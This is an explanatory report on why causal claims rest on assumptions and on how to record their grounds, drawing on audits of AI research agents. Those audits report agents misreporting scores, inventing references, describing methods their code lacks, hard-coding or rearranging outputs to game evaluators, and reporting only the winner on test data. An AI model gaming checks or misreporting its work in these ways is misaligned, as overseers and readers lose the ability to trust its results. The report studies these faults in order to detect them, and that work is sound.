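# Recording the theorem or assumption behind each causal claim an automated system makes

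## Why does every causal conclusion rest on something besides the data?

A causal claim is a statement about what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another, such as that a drug lengthens life or that a new road cuts travel times. Statistical software and AI agents now produce these claims faster than people can check them, often as a diagram with one arrow per claim. Recording the grounds of a claim means writing next to it what the system based it on, which might be a theorem whose conditions hold, an experiment, or an assumption that a person supplied. These records are needed because data from passive observation, however plentiful, do not by themselves determine what an intervention would do. This is an old point about cause and effect that computer scientists have since made exact.

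### Seeing and doing

Two variables are associated when knowing one improves a guess about the other. Anyone with enough data can measure an association, because it depends only on the variables' joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the system's other mechanisms unchanged. P(Y | X = 2) usually denotes the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be 2, and P(Y | do(X = 2)) the distribution of Y after someone sets X to 2.

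*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two dice to illustrate the distinction between observing a value and setting it. An observer sees only the sum of the dice and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If the observer instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as for any roll of two dice.

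An association in observed data can have the opposite sign from the effect of intervening. In an example by the same authors, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients develop hypertension, nobody else does, and physicians usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the medical records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if physicians gave the drug to everybody, and 40 per cent would survive if they withheld it from everybody.

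The records do narrow the possibilities a little. In this population, 29 per cent of patients took the drug, and 21.5 per cent of all patients took it and survived. Those outcomes would be the same if everybody were treated, but the records don't show how the other 71 per cent would have fared on the drug. Survival under universal treatment could therefore be anywhere from 21.5 to 92.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, survival if nobody took the drug could be anywhere from about 23 to 52 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the records alone can't show whether the drug helps.

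### Models that fit every dataset equally well

The problem arises with only two variables. Suppose X causes Y, where X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals 0.5X plus independent, mean-zero normal noise of variance 0.75. Then Y has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.5. Now suppose instead that Y causes X, where Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X equals 0.5Y plus independent noise of the same kind. Both variables again have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is again 0.5. Means, variances and covariance fully determine a two-variable normal distribution, so the two models have the same joint distribution.

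The two models give different results when we set X to 2. In the first, Y equals 0.5 × 2 plus noise, so its mean is 1. In the second, X does not appear in the equation for Y, so the mean of Y stays at 0.

Other models also fit the same data. A hidden variable might drive both X and Y, with neither affecting the other. Or a hidden variable might raise both, contributing 0.7 to the covariance, while X itself lowers Y by 0.2 per unit, which still gives a total of 0.5.

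| What generates the data | Mean of Y among cases where X is 2 | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable causes both, and X lowers Y | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

A million observations would determine the first column of numbers but not the other two. Any dataset is as probable under one of these models as under another, so no statistical test can favour one of them. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, contrasts causal assumptions with the prior beliefs that Bayesian statisticians assign to a model's parameters, which matter less as the sample grows. Causal assumptions matter just as much however large the sample is.

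### Causal graphs and the conditions that tie them to data

Researchers draw models like these as causal graphs, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the standard version, no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. When an analyst wants to know the effect of one variable on another, a common cause of both is a confounder. In the drug example, resistance is a confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

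An analyst already needs some causal knowledge to tell a confounder from a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome, because both are associated with the treatment and the outcome. Pearl points out that defining a confounder by those associations therefore fails, since the definition also includes variables on the path, which are not confounders.

Inferring a causal graph from data requires assumptions that connect the two. Suppose rain wets the pavement and wet pavement makes people slip (rain → wet pavement → slips). If we already know whether the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict slips. Rain and slips are then independent given the state of the pavement, which separates them in the graph. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that every separation in the true graph appears in the data as an independence of this kind.

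Arrows that point into the same variable behave differently. If a street-cleaning lorry also wets the pavement, the graph has rain → wet pavement ← lorry, which makes wet pavement a collider. Rain and the lorry may be unrelated in general, but on a day when the pavement is wet, learning that the lorry stayed in its depot makes rain much more likely.

The faithfulness condition, the converse of the Markov condition, requires every independence in the data to come from a separation in the graph rather than from coincidence. Under both conditions, and with no hidden common causes, an analyst can work out which variables have an arrow between them and where two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third, called a collider. Graphs that agree on those two features form a Markov equivalence class, and independence tests cannot tell them apart. The chain from rain to slips is in the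 same class as the absurd chain in which slips wet the pavement and the wet pavement causes rain. Likewise, X → Y and Y → X form a class. According to *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026), observational data cannot narrow the graph down further than its class when the data are discrete or the model is linear with normal noise. Uehara (2026) states in *Iterative Causal Discovery* that more samples will not distinguish the graphs within a class, and that only an experiment or a restriction on the form of the mechanisms will. Certain theorems determine an arrow's direction given such a restriction.

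Faithfulness fails when two causal routes cancel. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through a case with three variables. If A raises B by 0.5 per unit, B raises C by 0.6, and A also lowers C directly by 0.3, the two routes from A to C sum to zero, and A looks unrelated to something it causes. Exact cancellation has probability zero when the strengths come from a continuous distribution, which is the standard defence of faithfulness, but in a finite sample a near-cancellation looks just like an exact one. Uhler and colleagues showed that near-cancellations can be surprisingly common even in graphs of ten variables with about two neighbours each.

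Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found the same in nonlinear models. They required every real dependence to exceed a minimum correlation. In sparse six-variable graphs, about half the distributions passed at a minimum of 0.03, and about a fifth at 0.1. They also generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, fitted neural networks of the same design as those that produced the data, and scored every possible graph. They recovered the right structure for 34 of the datasets with 2,500 samples, and for 35 with 8,000. The data were synthetic, and other methods might do somewhat better, but the setting was about as favourable as a researcher could make it.

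The remaining condition, that there are no hidden common causes, is called causal sufficiency. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) treats violations of it as inevitable in real data, because nobody can measure every variable.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the two-variable example is an instance of a general result, not a quirk of the normal distribution. They sort questions into a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three layers: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened had things gone otherwise. For a particular system, a layer collapses into a lower one if complete knowledge of the lower layer would determine every answer in the upper one. The causal hierarchy theorem is the result that the layers almost never collapse.

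"Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. Exceptions still exist. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y copies X, observation and experiment together settle every question about what would have happened otherwise.

That exception concerns the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any causal model, another model has the same observational distribution but gives a different answer about some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, the second model can have a single hidden variable that drives them all. If they are independent, it can contain an effect that doesn't show in the data. Suppose X and Y are two fair coins, independent in the data. In the first model, setting X to 1 does nothing,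 and Y is 1 half the time. In the second, X does affect Y, but only in circumstances where X is never 1 unless forced to be. Setting X to 1 then makes Y equal 1 three quarters of the time, even though both models produce the same observational data.

Causal inference is still possible, as the paper notes in a footnote. Much of the field consists of identification results, which show that a causal quantity can be derived from the available data under stated assumptions. The theorem implies that not all questions about interventions can be answered without assumptions, but particular questions may still have partial answers, like the wide ranges in the drug example.

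Not every causal assumption can be replaced by testing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that no amount of data could verify an assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactual results from experimental ones in general, even if we know the order of the variables in time.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures, in bits, how much causal information is missing from observational data. In one example, a fair coin sets the first variable, and each other variable copies its parent in a branching tree of arrows. Whatever the shape of the tree, an observer sees all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. Ten variables allow a billion such trees, and each gives different answers about interventions. These systems are extreme because they have no randomness after the first coin flip. In milder systems, assumptions can recover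 much of the missing information. If the noises are independent and every combination of values can occur, knowing the graph leaves only a small, fixed number of bits missing. With hidden common causes, the graph may not be enough, and in Emadi's example the missing information still grows in proportion to the number of variables.

A system that takes in observational data and outputs "X causes Y" has used an assumption, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Pearl states the rule as "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", and counts faithfulness among such assumptions, so the rule also applies to algorithms that learn graphs from data. The assumption may be hard to see. Uehara notes that several popular algorithms return an arrow with a definite direction for every connected pair because that is their output format. Where the data leave the direction open,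 the optimisation picks one, and the user cannot tell which arrows were chosen this way. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that when AI agents help with such analyses, the provenance of an arrow, meaning the recorded data, code and steps behind it, is part of what the arrow means.

Replication does not expose a bad assumption either. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (Ramos, 2026) considers an outcome whose true cause nobody can measure, and a dataset with many by-products of that cause that do not affect the outcome. An analyst tests each by-product and, assuming no hidden confounders, reads a significant association as an effect. As the sample grows, the probability of a false causal conclusion tends to 1. The proof is nearly immediate, since the associations are real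 and a good test will find them. A second team with a larger sample would most likely find them again for the same reason.

### What an experiment adds

Randomisation replaces whatever normally determines X with a chance process unconnected to anything else in the system. Cox (2004) credits the statistician R. A. Fisher with showing that this supports conclusions about treatment effects, with the uncertainty calculated from the randomisation itself. In the two-variable example, an experimenter could flip a coin to set X to 0 or 2. If X causes Y, the average Y of the two groups will differ by 1. If instead Y causes X, or a hidden variable causes both, the averages will not differ, and telling those two cases apart takes a second experiment that sets Y.

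Experiments need assumptions too, though these are usually more manageable. Participants must take the treatment they are assigned. If some refuse, Pearl explains, the analyst must add assumptions, such as that the assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken, and may get a range for the effect instead of a single number. One person's treatment must not change another's outcome, which is a poor assumption for vaccines. The procedure must change X and nothing else that matters, so it is a problem if patients can guess which pill is real. Participants who drop out must not differ between the groups in ways that affect the result. Applying the result to other people or to a later year assumes that the mechanism is the same.

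Even a perfect trial leaves some causal questions open. Suppose half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities predict the same trial results, so a doctor who wants to know whether the treatment killed a particular patient needs more than those results.

### A vocabulary for recording grounds

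Suppose a phone app logs its owner's habits and sleep, and the log shows forty minutes less sleep after evenings with coffee. If the app concludes that evening coffee shortens sleep and lets later steps rely on that conclusion, such as planning next week's reminders, it has made a *commitment*. But late work could easily cause both the coffee and the short night. As long as nothing available justifies the causal claim, the app should decline to commit, which is an *abstention*. Abstaining is different from concluding that coffee is harmless, and it is more useful if the app adds what would settle the question, such as tossing a coin each evening for a month to decide whether to drink coffee.

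Suppose the owner does so, and sleeps thirty-five minutes less after the coffee evenings, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The experiment is now the *licence* for the claim, meaning what permits the app to make it. The experiment depends on *assumptions* that the log has not established, namely that the owner obeyed the coin and that coffee evenings did not differ in some other way, such as a later bedtime. A licence can also be a theorem, a rule of inference or an expert's statement. For example, the owner can tell the app that a bad night's sleep does not affect the traffic outside, which rules out one direction for the link between traffic noise and sleep. Before applying a theorem, the app should run a *precondition test*, a statistical check for signs that the theorem's conditions fail, though passing the test does not prove that they hold.

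A *certificate* is the record attached to one claim. The certificate for the claim about coffee would hold the coin tosses, the sleep times, the comparison between them and the assumptions. A sceptical friend could redo the subtraction and ask about bedtimes without repeating the search of the whole log that first led the app to coffee. Uehara uses much of this vocabulary for a system that learns causal graphs, and also attaches certificates to the undecided arrows, each with the question an expert would have to answer.

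The *audit trace* is the ordered record of the whole run. Here it would show an abstention in March, the coin experiment in April, a commitment in May, and then a retraction after the owner mentions in June having stayed up to watch films on most of the coffee nights.

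## What goes wrong when automated conclusions cannot be traced, and do records help?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from AI research agents. These are programs built on language models that take a research problem, write and run code, and write up the results as a paper. The paper looks finished, but its readers rarely see the code and logs behind it. Several teams have now checked those files to see how often the paper matches what the agent did.

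### Google's audit of 75 papers

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) gave five research systems the same five problems from computer engineering, such as scheduling database transactions. Each system attempted each problem three times, which produced 15 papers per system. Four were existing open-source projects. The fifth, also called ScientistOne, was the team's own system, designed to keep a link from every claim to its evidence. All five ran on the same language model.

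The team then put each paper through four checks:

- Score verification re-runs the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper. The permitted difference is 1 per cent, or three standard deviations of the evaluator's own output if that is larger.
- The specification check uses language models to look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by hard-coding the answers to known test cases.
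- Reference verification looks up every bibliography entry in scholarly databases.
- Method-code alignment uses language models to compare the method section with the code. A paper fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

Human reviewers confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged and a sample of the fourth check's verdicts. One problem's score depends on hardware speed, so score verification covers only 12 papers per system.

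| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | References that do not exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

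Many of the failures began when one stage of a system passed its work to the next. When AI Scientist-v2 writes a paper, it receives summaries from every stage. In four of its seven score failures, it reported a number from a different stage than the one that produced the submitted code. One paper gives a score of 25.39 for code that scores 22.79.

AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate stages, and the writing stage gets no information about how the code works. One of its papers presents a transaction scheduler called STAR, with a compact encoding of conflicts and a fast approximate cost model. The submitted code contains neither feature, but checking the score alone would not have revealed this, because the re-runs averaged 3,214, about 3 per cent below the paper's 3,311.

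DeepScientist and AI-Researcher produced references from the language model's memory, which explains most of the invented ones. AI Scientist-v2 looks up its references before writing and invented none, so retrieval seems to be enough to prevent the problem without the rest of ScientistOne's system.

Before writing a paper, ScientistOne drafts a narrative and tags each factual claim with a log line, a score, a reference or a test result. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is right. A language model checks for contradictions and overclaiming, and the system revises the draft until the problems are gone or the draft stops improving. After the paper is written, a verifier compares each claim with its tagged source. ScientistOne's one misaligned paper got through all these checks. It describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the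 code is a fixed routing rule that never calls one.

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's summary of the work, requires that every claim have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain actually support the claim. It gives a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" as an example of a misdescribed method from the competing systems, but the full paper attributes that solver to ScientistOne.

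The table calls for caution, partly because the team was auditing its own system with its own checks. AI Scientist-v2 is built to train neural networks, and the team had to rewrite many of its instructions before it produced valid solutions. They advise leaving it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on method-code alignment. ScientistOne's zero for rule-breaking is also too low, because one of its programs raises its score by rearranging columns in a way the evaluator doesn't notice. Only one of the five model judges objected, short of a majority, so the paper counts as clean. A DeepScientist paper with the same trick also counts as clean, because only two judges objected. Meng and colleagues accept that their checks miss failures and that the true rates are probably higher for every system.

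The systems also differ in much besides their record-keeping, so the audit can't show how much of ScientistOne's advantage came from the chains of evidence. Keeping those chains did not stop ScientistOne from beating the published human result on all five problems, although three of the other systems did better on transaction scheduling.

### Claims that drift from their evidence

Research plans change during a project, and the conclusion may not change with them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction to its predictions. The agent's first attempt replaced the model instead. The score from that attempt compares two rival models and does not measure whether a correction helps.

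Claim drift is an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system still presents as supported and the evidence attributed to it. The cited source may not support the idea, the code that ran may not match the design described, or the experiments may not support the conclusion as worded. A change of plan is not drift if the system documents it and revises the conclusion to fit.

Wang and colleagues built Xcientist, a system that keeps source passages, design revisions and test results connected as the work changes. They compared its records with those of three other systems on three problems: memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. A language model judged each claim, at each link that applied to it, as supported, drifted or unverifiable. Their main measure is the share of claims judged drifted or unverifiable. Across the nine combinations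 of problem and link, this share ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent for Xcientist and from 10 to 100 per cent for the other systems. Xcientist had the lowest rate in all nine.

The authors call this measure the audit claim drift rate, which is a slightly misleading name, because most of what it counts is missing evidence. The team later had a language model with web access search more widely for evidence on every record that had been unverifiable. Their counts, added up over the three problems, look like this:

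| System | Records | Mismatch confirmed at first | Unverifiable at first | Of those, mismatch after wider search | Supported after wider search | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 | 39 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 | 46 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 | 28 | 7 |
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 22 | 3 |

At first, Xcientist and EvoScientist both had confirmed mismatches in fewer than 1 per cent of records. An auditor could not verify 7 per cent of Xcientist's records, compared with 50 per cent of EvoScientist's.

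The wider search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable records, so a gap in the record is poor evidence that a claim is false. But the gaps had also hidden real faults. The first pass confirmed 14 mismatches in the three comparison systems, and the wider search found another 34 in those systems and one in Xcientist.

Here too, a team assessed its own system. Each system was assessed on its own claims, which differed in number and kind, and nobody tested which part of Xcientist made the difference. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they changed six labels, all to "supported", mostly because they recovered files that the automated review had lacked.

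### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents had made up the unsupported numbers in their papers. It used *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. The benchmark's organisers released the files behind all 135 submissions. Their official judge, a language model, passed only 21 for integrity.

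The judge seldom found outright cheating. For example, results written directly into the code caused failures on 1 per cent of the relevant criteria. Mismatches between the paper and the work were far more common, with failures on 52 per cent of the criteria that compared the description with the code. In one typical case, a paper reports 400 rounds of training but the logs show 320. In another, the paper reports ten repetitions but the agent ran nine.

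Alfaqeeh and colleagues then tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear as a result anywhere. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers came from the wrong source, a share that falls to 81 per cent after adjusting for the sampling method.

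The mistakes are fairly ordinary. One paper reports the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another reports a standard deviation as an error rate. A third reports that a method increases the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files is a time in seconds. Even the six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed them without saving them.

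Both annotators co-authored the study, but they worked without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checker described below. They agreed on 94 per cent of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

#### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automated test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, can't catch a misplaced number, because such a number is by definition somewhere in the files. In this sample, 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers passed the test.

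Checking numbers against the files isn't much better at catching invented ones, because these runs leave behind thousands of values and a few digits will often match one by accident. In one test, real numbers were shifted by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590, and 88 per cent of the shifted numbers still matched some entry in the files.

ScientistOne's tags help by narrowing the search to a single log line. In the Google audit, 627 of 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers were within 5 per cent of the value on the line the system had tagged. The audit compared only values, so a tag on the wrong line would also pass if that line contained a similar number.

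Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares words. It first finds every entry in the result files whose value rounds to the reported number. Then it takes the set of words C around the number in the paper, such as the sentence or the table headings, and the set of words E that label the entry in the file. The score of an entry is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

which is high when the two sets share many words and neither has many others. If the paper's context has nine words, the label has four, and they share three, there are ten distinct words in all and the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32.

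The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are values slightly above and below the reported number. It certifies the number only if the number's best match scores at least 0.12 and higher than any decoy's best match. One paper reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the files contain 0.87487 under a nearly identical label. That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy's. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result, and the annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

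The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92 per cent. On submissions set aside until the rules were final, it was right on 27 of 29. But it certifies only about 23 per cent of the numbers in a typical submission, and more than half of those it leaves uncertified are traceable. A person therefore needs to check the uncertified numbers, and treating them as false would usually be a mistake.

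A language model given the same evidence as the checker accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two work better together. On data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

The study also gives a reason to distrust pass rates in this field, including the ones above. A second model judged 30 of the submissions under the official rules and passed 12, while the official judge passed 6. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, so the comparisons may be more reliable than the absolute figures.

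### Do logs and code help an auditor?

None of this shows directly that records make faults easier to find, which would require auditing the same projects with and without records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah made this comparison in 2025. Their automated auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time when given only the papers, and 74.0 per cent when also given the logs and code.

The auditor, a language model, looked for four faults in projects by two open-source research systems: choosing an unsuitable benchmark, letting test data leak into training, reporting only a flattering metric, and trying several methods on the test data before reporting the winner. Half of the 200 projects for each fault had it, so random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

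| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the winner | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones. It did much better with the records, but still flagged 30 per cent of sound projects. That would be a serious problem in practice, where faults are presumably less common than in this sample, which was deliberately made half faulty. If one project in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of the auditor's flags would be wrong.

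The researchers also planted some of the faults by editing the code and altering the logs to match, because leaked data and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' unprompted output. A planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one, and the auditor knew which fault to look for.

Reporting only the winner happened without anyone planting the error, and a finished paper can conceal it. The team gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and reversed the order of their test scores. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores, because researchers hold test data back for a final evaluation. One system, The AI Scientist v2, never picked the lowest-ranked candidate when the test scores agreed with the other results, but picked it in 49 per cent of trials after the reversal. The resulting paper would show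 one good test score, and readers would need the log to see the other four.

Later work supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. *ReproBridge* (2026) compared machine-learning code as originally released with a version prepared for reproduction. Every AI model that attempted the reproductions succeeded more often with the prepared version, whichever of two automated auditors checked the results. Two people also verified 818 of the outcomes by hand.

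*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some credited AI reviewers with reading the code. One scientist wrote that a reviewer had found a computational bias that nobody could have found from the manuscript. These are individual remarks rather than a measured effect.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the best test with human auditors so far, in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their system saves a checkpoint of every query, result and version of the code, and an AI audit agent can answer questions about the whole history. They inserted errors into research projects and asked people to find them. Among people who had the audit agent, the proportion of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high as among people who had only the paper and the code. But the second group could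 not use any AI tools, so the advantage may come from the records, the AI help, or both.

The same records also helped in an unplanned case. The audit agents found that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team identified the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap and re-ran the affected work. With only a finished paper, they would have had to start again or guess which round it was.

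Auditors with full access also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) recounts a reproduction effort whose organisers announced that a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim because they had compared running times in different units. It also describes a study in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes just returned the number printed in the paper. Audits therefore need records too, so that others can check their findings.

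### Causes go mostly unchecked

Suppose an agent analysed the medical records in the earlier drug example, found that patients who took the drug had a higher survival rate, and concluded that the drug saves lives. Its paper could pass all four of Google's checks. Re-running the code gives the same two survival rates, the method section describes the comparison accurately, the references exist, and the agent has broken no rule. Both rates also come from the right place in the files. But the conclusion is wrong, because fewer patients would survive if everybody took the drug than if nobody did.

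The standard behind the Google audit requires conclusions to follow from their supporting claims "through verifiable reasoning", but none of the four checks tests this, and Meng and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also state that a certified number may come from a flawed experiment. The four faults in the test of logs and code all concern how an agent measures performance, and none is a missing causal assumption.

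Xcientist comes closest to checking a causal claim. If a component improved a program's score, the score should get worse without it, and researchers can test this by removing the component. Xcientist's rules require a switch for every component and a run with each one turned off. In the traffic study, turning off a filter that the design relied on changed the average error by only 0.0019, so the system replaced the filter.

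In the memory study, the finished program answered questions more accurately than the one it started from and used 64 per cent less text per question. Some of its components were never tested separately, so the records support a claim about the program as a whole but not about those components. An agent that works from medical records cannot switch something off to test its effect, so it needs another basis for its causal claims.

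## What should the record of one causal claim contain?

Suppose an AI agent studies a year of bookings at a dental practice, where receptionists text some patients the day before an appointment. Of the 3,000 patients who got a text, 85.3 per cent turned up, compared with 84.3 per cent of the 3,000 who got none. The texts look almost useless. But the receptionists gave priority to people who had booked more than two weeks ahead, and those people are more likely to forget. So the agent compares patients who booked equally early:

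| | Got a text | Of those, attended | Got no text | Of those, attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked within two weeks | 1,000 | 92% | 2,000 | 89% |
| Booked earlier | 2,000 | 82% | 1,000 | 75% |

Half the patients fall in each row. The agent therefore estimates that 87 per cent would attend if the practice texted everybody (the average of 92 and 82), and 82 per cent if it texted nobody (the average of 89 and 75). The agent concludes that a text raises attendance by 5 percentage points.

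### Logs, provenance, explanations and certificates

The practice could keep four kinds of record about this conclusion, and people often confuse them.

| Record | What it would contain here | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 14:02 opened the bookings file; 14:03 ran a comparison; 14:05 ran an adjusted comparison; 14:09 wrote the report | What did the agent do, and when? | Which of these steps does the conclusion depend on? |
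| Provenance | The 5-point figure came from version 1.4 of the adjustment script, run on the bookings file of 2 March | Where did the number come from? | Why would this calculation reveal an effect of the texts? |
| Explanation | "Texts help people remember, and I allowed for how early they booked" | How does the agent justify the conclusion to a person? | Did the agent really reason this way, and is the reason good enough? |
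| Certificate | The theorem behind the adjustment, the conditions it needs, the tests of those conditions, and who vouched for the rest | What permits the conclusion? | Are the untested conditions true? |

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where logs were little help. The original version of The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23 per cent more computation, and the agent still reported better efficiency. The logs showed what had run and how much computation it used, but not why the agent had treated higher accuracy as efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

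Asking the agent for its reasons is not a reliable remedy. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) cites experiments in which language models' written reasoning was an inaccurate account of what had driven their answers. It also cites experiments in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut or corrupted the written reasoning.

A certificate avoids this problem because its validity does not depend on what went on inside the agent. If the theorem applies and its conditions hold, the conclusion follows, even if the agent guessed it. The log is still useful because only it would show whether the agent tried other adjustments before choosing which one to report.

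### Why provenance is not enough

The standard vocabulary for provenance is the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013), which has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a painting. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

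In the dental case, the bookings file and the 5-point figure are entities, the run of the script is an activity, and the AI agent and the practice are agents. The run *used* the file and *generated* the figure, and the figure *derives from* the file. Anyone who doubts the figure can follow these links back to the file and ask whether it was complete.

Derivation here means that one thing influenced the making of another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the picture, but we wouldn't normally say the picture derives from the paint. The standard has no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

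The agent's misleading first comparison, which put the difference at 1 point, would have almost the same provenance as the adjusted one: the same file, the same agent and a different script. The links would not show that only one script allows for booking time, or why that matters. The standard allows extensions, so a developer could store a list of assumptions as another entity, but the standard's core relations would express only that the run used the list. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, point out that a derivation record cannot distinguish an input the claim needs from one that was merely present. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that provenance does not guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran.

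A nanopublication records a single claim together with its provenance. According to the documentation for nanopub, a software library for creating nanopublications, each one contains an assertion, an account of how the assertion came about, and details of the publication itself, such as its author, date and licence terms. The dental agent might publish the assertion "reminder texts increase attendance", with a description of the study as its provenance.

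A nanopublication's web address contains a hash, a short code computed from the entire content. Changing even one character changes the hash, so readers can check that they have the exact version somebody cited, as *Nanopublications* (2018) explains. The format has had some use. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) counts roughly 80,000 signed nanopublications in the current system and about 11 million older ones, most of them unsigned.

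This gives a claim a permanent identity, which a certificate also needs. But the provenance part may describe the type of study and its settings without naming any causal assumptions.

### The warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the missing part the *warrant* in 1958. In his example, as Chang and Chang retell it, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. The birthplace is the *grounds* and the nationality is the *claim*. The warrant is the general rule that connects them, that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The statutes behind that rule are its *backing*. "Presumably" is the *qualifier*, which gives the strength of the claim. The *rebuttal* is the exception that would defeat the claim, for instance that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

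In the dental case, the grounds are the attendance figures and the claim is that texts raise attendance. The warrant is a theorem about adjustment. Suppose that, among patients who booked equally early, whether somebody got a text was unrelated to how likely they were to attend anyway. Suppose also that every group contains both patients who got a text and patients who didn't. Then

P(attend | do(text)) = Σ P(attend | text, b) × P(b),

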